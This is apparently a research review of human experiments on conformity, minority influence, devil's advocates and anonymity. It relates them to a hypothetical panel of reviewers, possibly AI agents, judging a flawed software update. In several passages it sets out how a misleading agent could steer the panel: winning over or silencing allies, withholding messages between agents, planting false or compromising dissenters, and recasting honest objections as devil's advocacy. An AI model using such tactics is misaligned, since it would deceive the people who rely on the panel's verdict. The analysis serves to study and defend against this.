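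A single refusal may have far less effect than two. In 2009, Jerry Burger published a milder, partial replication of Milgram's obedience study. When one confederate refused to go on at around 90 volts, 63 percent of subjects were still willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 70 percent of those who saw nobody refuse. Burger's confederate quit before the learner had demanded to be let out, and the procedures also differed in other ways, so it's hard to say whether the number of rebels or their timing explains the weaker result.

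Milgram ran only one version with rebelling peers, on 40 people, and historians have since found discrepancies between his published descriptions and what happened in the laboratory. The drop from 25 to 4 is far too large to be chance, but it is better evidence of what two allies can do together, with reasons and a good moment to act, than of what one ally can do.

### Independence on a later task

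Asch's subjects lost their independence when their partner deserted them, which suggests that an ally helps only while present. *Modelling courage* (Nemeth and Chiles, 1988) suggests instead that the benefit can outlast the ally's presence. People in groups of four judged the color of blue slides. In some groups one member consistently called them green, in others one member did so inconsistently, and in the rest nobody dissented. Later, the same people judged red slides while a majority repeatedly called them orange.

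Subjects who had seen someone dissent conformed substantially less to the new majority, even if the dissenter had been inconsistent. Those who had seen consistent dissent were almost completely independent. The dissenter had been wrong about the blue slides and had said nothing about the red ones, so the subjects can't have been relying on that person's answers. They had apparently learned from the example that a person can disagree with everyone else and keep doing so. Nemeth later summarized this research in *Minority Influence Theory* (2010), writing that dissenters, even when wrong, "liberate people to say what they believe".

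The two results are compatible if people remember the last thing the ally did. Asch's subjects saw their partner give in, while those who saw consistent dissent in Nemeth and Chiles' experiment saw someone hold out to the end. Asch's partner who left for an appointment never gave in either, and some of his effect also lasted after he left.

Showing a group's members some dissent before a steered discussion would be useful preparation if the effect Nemeth and Chiles found carried over. Both of their tasks involved naming the color of a slide, and the subjects could see the right answer for themselves. The effect may not extend to a technical argument or last for months.

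### How a manipulator can defeat an ally

In Asch's experiments, the subject was right and the majority wrong on every critical trial, and Asch could supply a truthful partner because he knew the answer. The organizer of a real panel usually doesn't know it, so an ally has to come from among the members, and somebody who wants to steer the group can try to influence that person.

Sometimes no work is needed to deprive a dissenter of an ally, because the ally speaks too late. Suppose two members of the software panel have noticed the flaw, but one waits to hear the others before saying so. If everyone who speaks before the other member calls the update safe, that member is in the position of Asch's lone subject. When members vote once, aloud and in turn, support that comes after the member has voted is useless. In multi-agent debate, an agent can change its answer in the next round, so a late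 ally may still help, but less so if the agent has come to believe the answer it gave to fit in.

If the ally does speak up, a misleading agent can concentrate on winning that member over and needn't persuade the more stubborn of the two. Once the ally publicly changes sides, the other loses the support and also sees someone who had found the flaw decide that it doesn't matter. Judging by the partner who left the room in Asch's experiment, removing the ally is less effective among people than getting the ally to change sides. But someone who controls the messages between AI agents can remove an ally more thoroughly than Asch could, because if the program never delivers the ally's answer, the other agent doesn't know it had an ally.

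A manipulator can also plant a false ally. Asch's deserting partner was a confederate following a script, and an accomplice could do the same by objecting to the update, examining the code, and then announcing that the objection has been answered. In Asch's experiment, the desertion returned conformity only to the level seen with a unanimous majority, so the tactic may not produce extra votes. But it makes the agreement look as though it had survived a challenge, which could reassure whoever relies on the panel's verdict.

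The compromising dissenter would be harder to spot. While the other accomplices argue for installing the flawed update on every machine, one proposes installing it on half of them first. An honest member who would have rejected the update may settle for that, as many of Asch's subjects settled for the middle line, and the update still gets installed.

An ally makes people more independent, but whether that improves the group's answer depends on who was right to begin with. If one honest member has misread the code and the others are about to correct the error, a misleading agent can side with the mistaken member and make it easier to hold out. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the majority in them was always wrong when a subject resisted it.

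Even a loyal and correct ally may not be enough to change the result of a vote. In a five-person group, two members who have found the flaw can keep each other from giving in and still lose three to two. To win, they have to persuade at least one member of the majority, which the partner in Asch's experiments never had to do.

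## Human experiments on consistent minorities

To win a vote, a minority has to change minds as well as hold out. In the 1960s the French social psychologist Serge Moscovici began to study how minorities change minds. Galileo and the suffragettes had neither numbers nor authority when they started, so neither of the pressures that Deutsch and Gerard described worked in their favor. Moscovici thought they had succeeded through consistency. People who keep giving the same answer and refuse to compromise create a conflict that others can't easily ignore, and they seem to have a reason for what they say.

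### Blue slides called green

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, reversed Asch's design by putting the confederates in the minority. Each group had four real subjects and two confederates. All six first passed a color vision test, so nobody could attribute the confederates' answers to color blindness. They then named the colors of a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. According to tutor2u's study notes, *Minority Influence*, the experiment involved 172 women and 36 slides.

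In the consistent condition, both confederates called every slide green. In the inconsistent condition they called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue. Control groups had no confederates, and their members answered privately. A handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), *Minority Influence*, gives the results, along with those of a 1976 experiment in which Moscovici and Lage added groups with four confederates and only two subjects:

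| Confederates | "Green" answers, 1969 | "Green" answers, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two of six, inconsistent | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two of six, consistent | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four of six, inconsistent | not tested | 12.07% |
| Four of six, consistent | not tested | 40.16% |

The consistent minority's 8.42 percent comes to an average of about three slides out of 36 per subject. That effect is small, but the inconsistent minority had almost none, even though it called 24 slides green.

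After the 1969 sessions, each subject separately named the colors of disks from the blue-green part of the spectrum, in what they thought was an unrelated study of vision. Those who had sat with the consistent minority called some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue. This shift was more common among subjects who had never said "green" in the group. The inconsistent minority produced no such shift, and neither did the consistent majority in 1976, although subjects had publicly agreed with it four times as often as with the consistent minority.

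A minority can vary its answers and still seem consistent. In a 1974 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, some confederates called the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the reverse. Participants answered "green" more often with these confederates than with confederates who said "green" every time, apparently because they could see a rule behind the varied answers.

### Conversion theory and its rival

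Moscovici explained these results with conversion theory, which holds that majorities and minorities make people think about different things. In *Studies in Social Influence*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) write that a person contradicted by a majority wonders why they don't see what everyone else sees. The person compares answers and may go along in public, but hardly looks at the slide again, so their private judgment doesn't change. Someone contradicted by a minority at first assumes the minority is wrong, but if it persists, they start checking its answer against the slide. They avoid agreeing aloud because that would make them a deviant too, but the checking can change what they see, and the change appears later in private.

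If the theory is right, a lone objector to the software update could lose the vote and still change how the others read the next update. That benefit would come too late to stop the flawed one.

The main rival theory needs only one process. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that the influence of any group, large or small, follows

I = sN^t

where N is the number of people exerting influence, s is the impact of one of them, and t is less than 1. Each additional person therefore adds less than the one before. When several people are the targets, they share the pressure, and each feels less of it.

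The best argument for this theory is that it explains minority influence without any special process. In one experiment, 1,008 people at Ohio State University signed their names under "yes" or "no" on questions about local newspapers, with other signatures already on the sheet. A single earlier signature drew 20 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen the opposite column. If the first person has the largest effect, a minority of one or two should have some influence. A single theory for majorities and minorities also suits real discussions better, since both sides try to persuade each other at once and a person can change sides without starting to think in a new way.

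The formula fits the color experiments less well. Latané and Wolf found that influence often grew with the square root of the number of people. If the pressure on each target falls by the same rule as targets are added, four confederates facing two subjects should have twice the impact of two confederates facing four. In the 1976 results, they had four times the impact. The formula also has no separate term for consistency, so a defender would have to count it as part of s. Latané and Wolf also note that their theory doesn't specify when a public opinion becomes a private one, whereas conversion theory makes its boldest prediction about that change.

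### The afterimage dispute

The test with the colored disks didn't settle whether private perception had changed. Moscovici and Personnaz conceded that subjects who had heard "green" many times might just have picked up the word. So they chose a measure that didn't involve the word, the afterimage a person sees on a white screen after staring at a color. Blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and green a red-purple one, which the subjects didn't know.

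Forty-six women at the University of Paris were each paired with one confederate. After the women had made a few private judgments, the experimenter told some of them that 81.8 percent of earlier participants had seen the blue slide as green, which put the confederate in the majority, and told the others that only 18.2 percent had, which put her in the minority. The confederate then called the slide green 15 times in a row. The subjects then judged the slide and its afterimage privately, first with her in the room and again after she had left for an "urgent appointment".

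Very few subjects said "green", but the afterimages of those who had faced the supposed minority shifted towards red-purple, and more so after the confederate left. In a second experiment, with 14 subjects in each condition, the average afterimage rating on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple rose from 5.10 to 6.59 when the confederate represented a minority and fell slightly when she represented a majority.

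If sound, this result would mean that a minority of strangers could change what a person sees without the person noticing. Two replication attempts appeared in the same issue of the same journal. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo, in *The influence of the minority on perception*, found no overall shift, only one among subjects who had become suspicious of the experiment. Suspicious subjects probably look harder at the slide, and the original slide let through a good deal of green light, so Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, used a purer blue. The afterimages then shifted in the opposite direction.

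Martin (1998) then ran five more experiments. Afterimages drifted towards red-purple during a session whether the confederate represented the majority or the minority, and they shifted after the influence only when more trials came after it than before. The first Paris experiment had that imbalance, with five trials before and 15 after. But the second had five trials in every phase, and drift alone wouldn't explain why only the minority condition shifted, so Martin's account doesn't explain all the original data. Still, two small experiments are weak support for such a surprising effect when several careful attempts to repeat it have failed.

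Moscovici and Personnaz had called their own finding "more suggestive than it is firmly established", but they were more confident about the theory. Responding to Doms and Van Avermaet, they wrote that even a complete refutation wouldn't prove the two kinds of influence identical, because "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". That may be so, but then laboratory results can offer the theory little support either.

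Evidence on opinions also counts against the claim that majorities change only what people say. In four experiments in 1987, Diane Mackie had people listen to a debate on American military policy, with four arguments on each side, and told them which side most students supported. People who had disagreed with the majority privately moved towards its view on both the original question and a related one, and the change was still present a week later. Other researchers, however, have found that people consider a minority's arguments more carefully than a majority's. Martin and Hewstone suggested in 2003 that people examine a majority's arguments carefully when the majority favours something that would harm them personally, and otherwise pay more attention to a minority's. Their two experiments supported this account, which departs from Moscovici's view that majorities and minorities each prompt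 only one kind of thinking.

### What 97 experiments found together

In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarizes the findings. People who had heard a minority's message agreed with it more than people who had heard no message, but the effect was only "small to moderate" when researchers asked directly about the issue. Majorities had more influence than minorities on answers to these direct questions.

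Minorities were significantly more influential on indirect questions than on direct ones, because people were less aware that their answers related to the message. For example, if a minority argued that corporations bear most of the blame for pollution, an indirect question would ask whether individuals bear most of it, and disagreement would count as influence. On measures like this, minorities and majorities were equally influential. Moscovici was therefore right that minorities influence people more than their direct answers show, but the data did not support his view that majority influence is only superficial.

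Minorities had no more influence when people answered the direct question privately than when they answered it publicly, so a secret ballot may not reveal the people a minority has converted. People seem reluctant to side with a deviant group even in their own minds. The panel's vote on the software update is a direct question, so it would measure the smaller of the two effects.

The reluctance depended on who the minority was. Direct and indirect influence differed clearly when the minority belonged to a group that many people at the time regarded as deviant, such as gay students or radical feminists. The gap disappeared when researchers described the minority only by its size, such as the 18 percent who held a view. A colleague who is simply outvoted is probably more like the second kind of minority.

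Minorities can also lose influence when others can easily explain their view as a mistake. In a 1984 experiment, Gabriel Mugny used a task like Asch's and found the usual pattern, in which a majority affected what people said and a minority affected a less obvious measure. When he first told subjects that the task involved optical illusions, the majority affected both measures and the minority affected neither. An engineer who is the only one to report a flaw in difficult code may face the same problem, since her colleagues know that anyone can misread code.

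### Wrong minorities and wider thinking

Charlan Nemeth, whose work on courage showed that dissent can make people more independent, argued that minorities are useful even if they persuade nobody. She thought that people who face a majority feel stress and concentrate on its answer, while people who face a minority are more relaxed, assume it is wrong, and look for other possibilities, some of which may be better than anyone's first idea.

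Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, asked groups of six to find a standard figure hidden inside more complicated drawings. Three of the six drawings contained it, one of them obviously. Either four or two members of each group were confederates, who gave the obvious answer and one difficult answer. The difficult answer was right in some groups and wrong in others. Subjects copied the confederates' answers more often when the confederates were the majority. When the confederates were the minority, subjects found more correct answers that no confederate had mentioned, whether or not the confederates were right. The number of new wrong answers didn't rise, so the subjects weren't just trying to be different.

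In *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990) played people recorded lists of words and told them that a minority or a majority had noticed a different category of word first. Those who heard about a minority remembered the lists better. However, at least one finding in Martin and Hewstone's *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* contradicted Nemeth's predictions. In that study, people saw a problem with its solution, then a second problem they could solve by analogy.

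A search for hidden figures favors this kind of defense because the answers are all in front of the subjects, who can check each new idea for themselves. The software panel is in a similar position if anyone can run the code. A wrong objection to one part of the update might then lead someone to examine another part and find the real flaw. If the panel can't check what it finds, wider thinking will give it more possibilities but won't help it decide which to believe.

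### How groups treat a persistent deviate

These experiments lasted about an hour, and unlike dissenters in a real group, the confederates did not have to live with the group's reaction afterwards. In 1951 the American psychologist Stanley Schachter placed confederates in newly formed student clubs that were discussing what to do with a juvenile delinquent. One confederate agreed with the group, another disagreed throughout, and a third started out opposed and gradually came to agree.

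Members directed much of their talk at the one who held out, trying to win him over. When they later rated one another and assigned committee jobs, they liked him least and tended to give him the work nobody wanted. They accepted the one who had come round to their view. A persistent dissenter therefore gets the group's attention, as Moscovici's theory requires, but may lose standing in the group. Butera and colleagues cite later work in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily get rid of them.

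In Mugny's experiments, people read texts from political minorities that held the same extreme position but expressed it either absolutely or with flexibility on a few points. Readers thought both equally consistent. The flexible texts generally won more open agreement, though there was usually no difference on indirect measures. An engineer who insists that a flaw is real but is willing to discuss how to fix it may therefore do better than one who refuses any discussion.

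### A liar can be consistent too

The confederates in the color experiments were misleading agents who posed as ordinary members of the group and gave a false answer they had agreed on beforehand. The experiments that established minority influence as a force for independence are therefore also direct evidence that two people working together can lead honest colleagues away from the truth.

Moscovici and Personnaz explained that they normally used two confederates because subjects could have dismissed one as eccentric or confused. When two apparently independent people give the same strange answer, the slide itself seems to be part of the reason. That inference would be reasonable if the two really were independent, but accomplices on a panel can exploit it by hiding that they have talked.

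A person who keeps objecting is probably sincere, because holding out against a group is unpleasant and the clubs in Schachter's experiment punished people who did it. An AI agent instructed to mislead has no friendships at stake and can repeat its answer as often as the procedure allows. It may even look more consistent than an honest dissenter, who has doubts and changes position when the evidence changes.

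An honest dissenter's main advantage is that closer scrutiny should favor the truth. Martin, Hewstone and Martin, in *Majority versus minority influence*, found that opinions people had formed after hearing a minority were more resistant to a later counterargument, but only if the minority's arguments had been strong. An engineer who can show colleagues the line of code that fails should therefore gain more from persistence than a liar who can't. But the experiment compared strong arguments with weak ones, and a capable misleading agent will try to write false arguments that look strong. The color experiments don't show how much telling the truth helps a minority, because they had no honest minority for comparison.

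### A quarter of the group

Minorities can also change what a group does without convincing anyone. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Partners changed every round, and each group soon settled on one name.

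Confederates then began to use a different name and never stopped. In the five groups where they made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name caught on.

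In Centola and colleagues' model, a large enough minority changes the group's choice of name through a feedback loop. Each person remembers the names that their last 12 or so partners used and types the most common one. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about 3 or 4 percent of the others will by chance have seen it more often than the old one and switch (this includes half of those who saw both equally often). Each switch makes the new name a little more common, which leads more people to switch. With a minority of 20 percent, only about 1 percent switch at first, and the process soon dies out. The threshold in the model is about 24 percent for large groups.

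Centola and colleagues stress that the threshold is not always a quarter. The supplement to their paper shows that it rises to 40 percent if people remember their last 100 partners, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. More importantly, neither name was correct. The subjects were paid to match their partners, so anyone who expected to meet the new name had a good reason to use it. A panel paid to find flaws in software has no such reason to match, so the result is weak evidence about whether a quarter of its members could persuade the rest to dismiss a flaw they can see.

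The experiment is more relevant to a group's working conventions, such as how serious a flaw must be before anyone reports it. There may be no right answer, and a member whose standard differs from everyone else's causes friction. A committed minority could shift the standard first, and honest members would then apply it to the update. The subjects could not tell the confederates from anyone else, and Centola and colleagues name governments' covert use of such minorities on social media as a likely application.

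## Human experiments on devil's advocates and real dissenters

In the experiments on minority influence, psychologists planted the dissenters. A real group may have nobody who disagrees, or nobody who will admit it, so some organizations appoint a devil's advocate. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth traces the role to the Catholic Church. From 1587 until 1983, the Church had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by alleging that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

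Appointing a critic guarantees that the group hears an objection even when everyone privately agrees. The students in Schachter's clubs disliked the member who kept disagreeing with them, but an appointed critic should be protected from this because the group gave her the job.

### Decisions with and without a critic

Most of the evidence in favor of devil's advocates comes from research on business strategy. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies, spanning fifty years, of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the critic also has to offer a counterproposal. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups using either technique made better decisions than groups using ordinary discussion aimed at consensus.

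Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with those of its members. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than their best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers as they gained experience with the techniques. The managers again made better decisions with a critic than without one, and reported rethinking their own assumptions more. With practice, their decisions improved further and took less time.

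Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of the experiments available by 1990 found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who were not. But these experiments often compared the devil's advocate with a weak alternative. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, describe the earlier gains as gains over "expert-based approaches", in which decision makers rely on a proposal from staff experts that nobody criticizes. In one such experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people received the expert's proposal or the devil's advocate's treatment on paper or on videotape. They couldn't argue with the critic, so the result mostly shows that seeing a plan along with its criticism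 is better than seeing the plan alone.

Some experiments put a live critic in the group. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a murder mystery designed as a hidden profile. Roberto (2012) explains that the researchers told one member of some groups to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage people to think differently. Those groups made better choices than groups that discussed the case freely, although Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer. In *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* (2018), 148 people in groups of four ranked supplies for surviving a shipwreck, and groups with an appointed critic were more accurate.

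Appointing a critic did not remove the friction. The murder-mystery groups with a critic had more personal conflict, the shipwreck groups felt less cohesive, and the managers were less willing to accept decisions reached with a critic's help. People may accept in principle that somebody has to object and still dislike the objections.

### The same words from a sincere dissenter

None of these experiments shows whether a devil's advocate is as effective as a real dissenter. Nemeth had long doubted it, and in 2001 she and her colleagues published two experiments on the question.

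In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth's team had picked a case in which everyone would favor a low award, and had written all the messages in advance. Each participant therefore read messages in which two of the others agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely favored a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments for the high award.

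Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view. Nemeth concludes that an appointed critic leads people to convince themselves that their original view was right.

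That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison she describes. Comparing a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter doesn't show that the participants would have been more open-minded with no critic at all. Listing arguments for one's view is also different from becoming more certain of it, though the two probably go together.

The other experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the trouble was that people didn't know what the advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice typed the same objections in every group. In one condition she was a member who disagreed. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the group knew she believed what she was arguing, knew she believed the opposite, or didn't know what she believed. Each participant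 then proposed as many solutions as possible.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people in any of the three devil's-advocate conditions. Knowing the advocate's real opinion made no significant difference. Most surprisingly, the sincere dissenter helped more than even the devil's advocate who was known to agree with her own arguments. Both held the same belief, the group knew it, and they used the same words. They differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play a role, and that request seems to have been enough to remove the benefit.

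Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage and that people don't engage with someone they can't persuade, since a role-player will keep objecting whatever they reply. Another possibility is that the chair's request gives the group an easy explanation for the objection. If the chair asked a colleague to criticize a software update, the others already know why she is doing it and don't have to wonder what she has seen, as they would if she had criticized it unprompted.

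### Groups that really disagree

Nemeth's participants only exchanged messages with a script. German and British psychologists, most of them working with Stefan Schulz-Hardt and Dieter Frey, studied live discussions among people who had formed their own opinions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already favored the same option, and in others one member favored a different option. Half of the conditions included a devil's advocate.

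The researchers wanted to know what each group would choose to read next. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already prefer, much as a software panel leaning towards "safe" might ask for the tests that the update passed. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate in preventing this. An appointed critic did still make the search less one-sided, according to Frey and Schulz-Hardt's (2001) summary of the wider research program, *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*.

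Confidence explains part of the difference. Three people who have independently reached the same opinion feel sure of it and see little reason to look for problems. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased information search in homogeneous groups*, found that like-minded groups with moderate confidence looked for information on both sides when they needed to prepare for counterarguments, but highly confident groups searched one-sidedly whatever the task. The other members of a like-minded group know that the devil's advocate agrees with them, so her objections may not reduce their confidence much.

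Real dissent and a devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups divide money between two options over several decisions, to see whether they would keep investing in a losing one. They did so less when the members really disagreed and the group also had a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may make it easier for members to voice a disagreement they already have.

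The best evidence on the quality of the final decision comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student received only part of this information, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and only two bad. Most students therefore initially preferred the wrong pilot.

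The experimenters asked the students for their preferences, formed the groups accordingly, and let them talk until they agreed:

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
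| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody was right. It didn't matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates. The groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for the groups that agreed. In one of the groups that agreed, the members only told each other whom they preferred and didn't mention a single fact.

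The improvement from 7 to 26 percent is only just statistically significant, and earlier results were mixed. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help when they first used a hidden profile, but 12 percent of their divided groups found the best option, compared with 24 percent of like-minded groups. Klocke (2007) found that initial disagreement improved decisions, though only in groups that received no other help. The statistical evidence for the jump to 62 percent is much stronger, but the experimenters couldn't randomly assign students to prefer the best pilot. The few who did prefer that pilot may have been unusually good judges or unusually persuasive.

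### Why the findings seem to conflict

Schweiger's managers did better with an appointed critic, while Nemeth's participants gained little from one. Both results can be right, because the business experiments compared a devil's advocate with no organized criticism and Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. Frey and Schulz-Hardt's results on information search fit both findings. Real disagreement helped most, an appointed critic helped somewhat, and agreement came last. An organization that can't find a real dissenter would still have reason to appoint a critic.

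The two groups of researchers also measured different things. The business experiments used ratings of decisions, while Nemeth counted thoughts and proposed solutions. In the pilot study, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that creative solutions aren't necessarily better, and that reading a different opinion on one's own may not have the same effect as discussing it in a group. They also suggest that devil's advocacy may improve decisions by giving the discussion a structure. If so, the benefit wouldn't depend much on whether people found the critic convincing, and a procedure that made the group go through the case against its plan might work as well.

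Real dissent also has drawbacks. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combined data from 78 articles and found that disagreement among top managers about strategy damages their relationships, disrupts their decision-making and harms the organization. Poor performance may cause some of the disagreement, since managers of a failing company have more to argue about. Top managers also have to keep working together, often without finding out who was right, whereas the students choosing a pilot knew there was a correct answer and were finished after 100 minutes.

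### A permanent devil's advocate

After Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian attack that began the 1973 war, it created a unit to contradict the assessments of other intelligence branches. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the unit dates from 1974 and is nicknamed Ifha Mistabra, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true."

In September 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, did not want a war. The head of the unit disagreed. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he wrote to all senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26 to say that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and he made the same case at two meetings that week. Hamas attacked on October 7. The account comes from a letter he wrote two months after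 the attack. He describes his warnings as being about Hamas's motives, so they may not have specified when or where an attack would come.

*One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that senior officials ignored both written warnings and that the unit had by then shrunk to a handful of people. Michel Wyss, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center (2024), describes a more general weakness. A devil's advocate who challenges every assessment will presumably be wrong most of the time, so the role becomes "routinized and ritualized", and people get used to hearing the unit's objections and proceeding anyway.

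The head of the unit apparently believed his warnings, which makes him similar to Nemeth's devil's advocate who agreed with her own arguments. His role alone doesn't explain why he failed, because sincere dissenters without such a role did no better. Wyss recounts that a noncommissioned officer in signals intelligence warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, and that her superiors dismissed the plan as "totally imaginative". A critic's sincerity may hardly matter when leaders are this sure of themselves.

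A government can also turn a sincere critic into a devil's advocate. George Ball, the American under secretary of state, opposed escalation in Vietnam in the 1960s. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the same administration, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. They regularly asked for his opinion and felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, but the escalation continued.

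### Who chooses the critic

Discounting a critic who has to object is partly rational. Suppose the members of the software panel think there is a 30 percent chance that the update has a serious flaw, and that a particular colleague would object 60 percent of the time if there were a flaw and 5 percent of the time if there weren't. If she objects of her own accord, the chance of a flaw rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.035), or about 84 percent, before she gives any reasons. If the panel has appointed her to object, she would have done so whether or not there was a flaw, so the chance stays at 30 percent unless her arguments change it.

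A misleading agent can use this against an honest dissenter. When she points out the flaw, the agent can thank her for playing devil's advocate and suggest moving on. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, but Ball's colleagues did something similar, apparently without meaning any harm.

The power to appoint the critic is more dangerous. A chair who wants the update installed can choose someone timid, or an accomplice who raises two weak objections and lets the others answer them. Like a planted ally who changes sides, such a critic only makes the decision look tested. If the misleading agent is appointed critic, it benefits whenever the honest members rightly lean towards rejecting the update, because its job is then to argue that the update is safe, and nobody can hold that against it.

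Choosing the devil's advocate by lot would stop a chair from picking a weak critic, although the draw could still select the misleading agent. A more demanding assignment might also help. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that, after deciding to buy a stock, spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then has to defend the memo under questioning. She considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. This procedure would also make a deliberately weak critique easier to spot.

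Another option is to invite someone who already disagrees. After the Church gave up the office of devil's advocate, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. He did, and the Church decided his argument was irrelevant.

A group that wants sincere dissenters must be able to recognize them, though. In Nemeth's experiments, the "authentic" dissent came from prewritten messages and a scripted accomplice. Participants thought harder because they believed that someone really disagreed with them, and a misleading agent that hid its purpose could create the same belief.

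## Human experiments on private judgments and anonymity

A group can also encourage honest disagreement by letting members answer privately. Asch tried this in a variation where the subject arrived late. The experimenter told him he could no longer answer aloud but could sit and write his answer when his turn came. The subject still heard nearly all the confederates name the wrong line. The 14 subjects who wrote their answers erred on 12.5 percent of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate, and five made no errors. None followed the majority when it chose the worst of the three lines.

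People judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so the majority still had some influence. The privacy was also incomplete, since Asch found that all but one subject expected the experimenter to compare their answers with the majority's. They said this had made no difference, but Asch gave that little weight because his subjects regularly underestimated the effect of their circumstances.

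### Anonymity and a written first answer

Deutsch and Gerard compared subjects who sat in a room with three confederates with subjects who sat in booths and answered by pressing a button. In some conditions subjects also wrote down their own judgment before seeing anyone else's. Some wrote it on a sheet that they would sign and hand in, some on an unsigned sheet that they would throw away, and some on a plastic-covered pad that they wiped clean after every trial. The table gives the average number of errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24:

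| First answer | Face to face | In booths |
|---|---|---|
| Not written down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Written on an erasable pad | not tested | 3.90 |
| Written on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Written on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Anonymity alone prevented only about one error per person. Many subjects in the booths didn't realize that the others couldn't identify them, and anonymity might have prevented more errors if they had. But Deutsch and Gerard concluded that even people who don't fear disapproval treat other people's answers as evidence.

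The booths didn't reliably remove social pressure either. Subjects who competed for theater tickets were just as anonymous, but they made far more errors than subjects who sat face to face with no prize.

Writing the answer on paper first cut errors in the booths by about three quarters, while using the erasable pad cut them by only a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people who wrote on paper felt that others might see their answers, even when they hadn't signed them. The pad could only stop people from misremembering what they had first thought. If Deutsch and Gerard were right, much of the protection came from another social pressure, the expectation that people will stand by what they have said.

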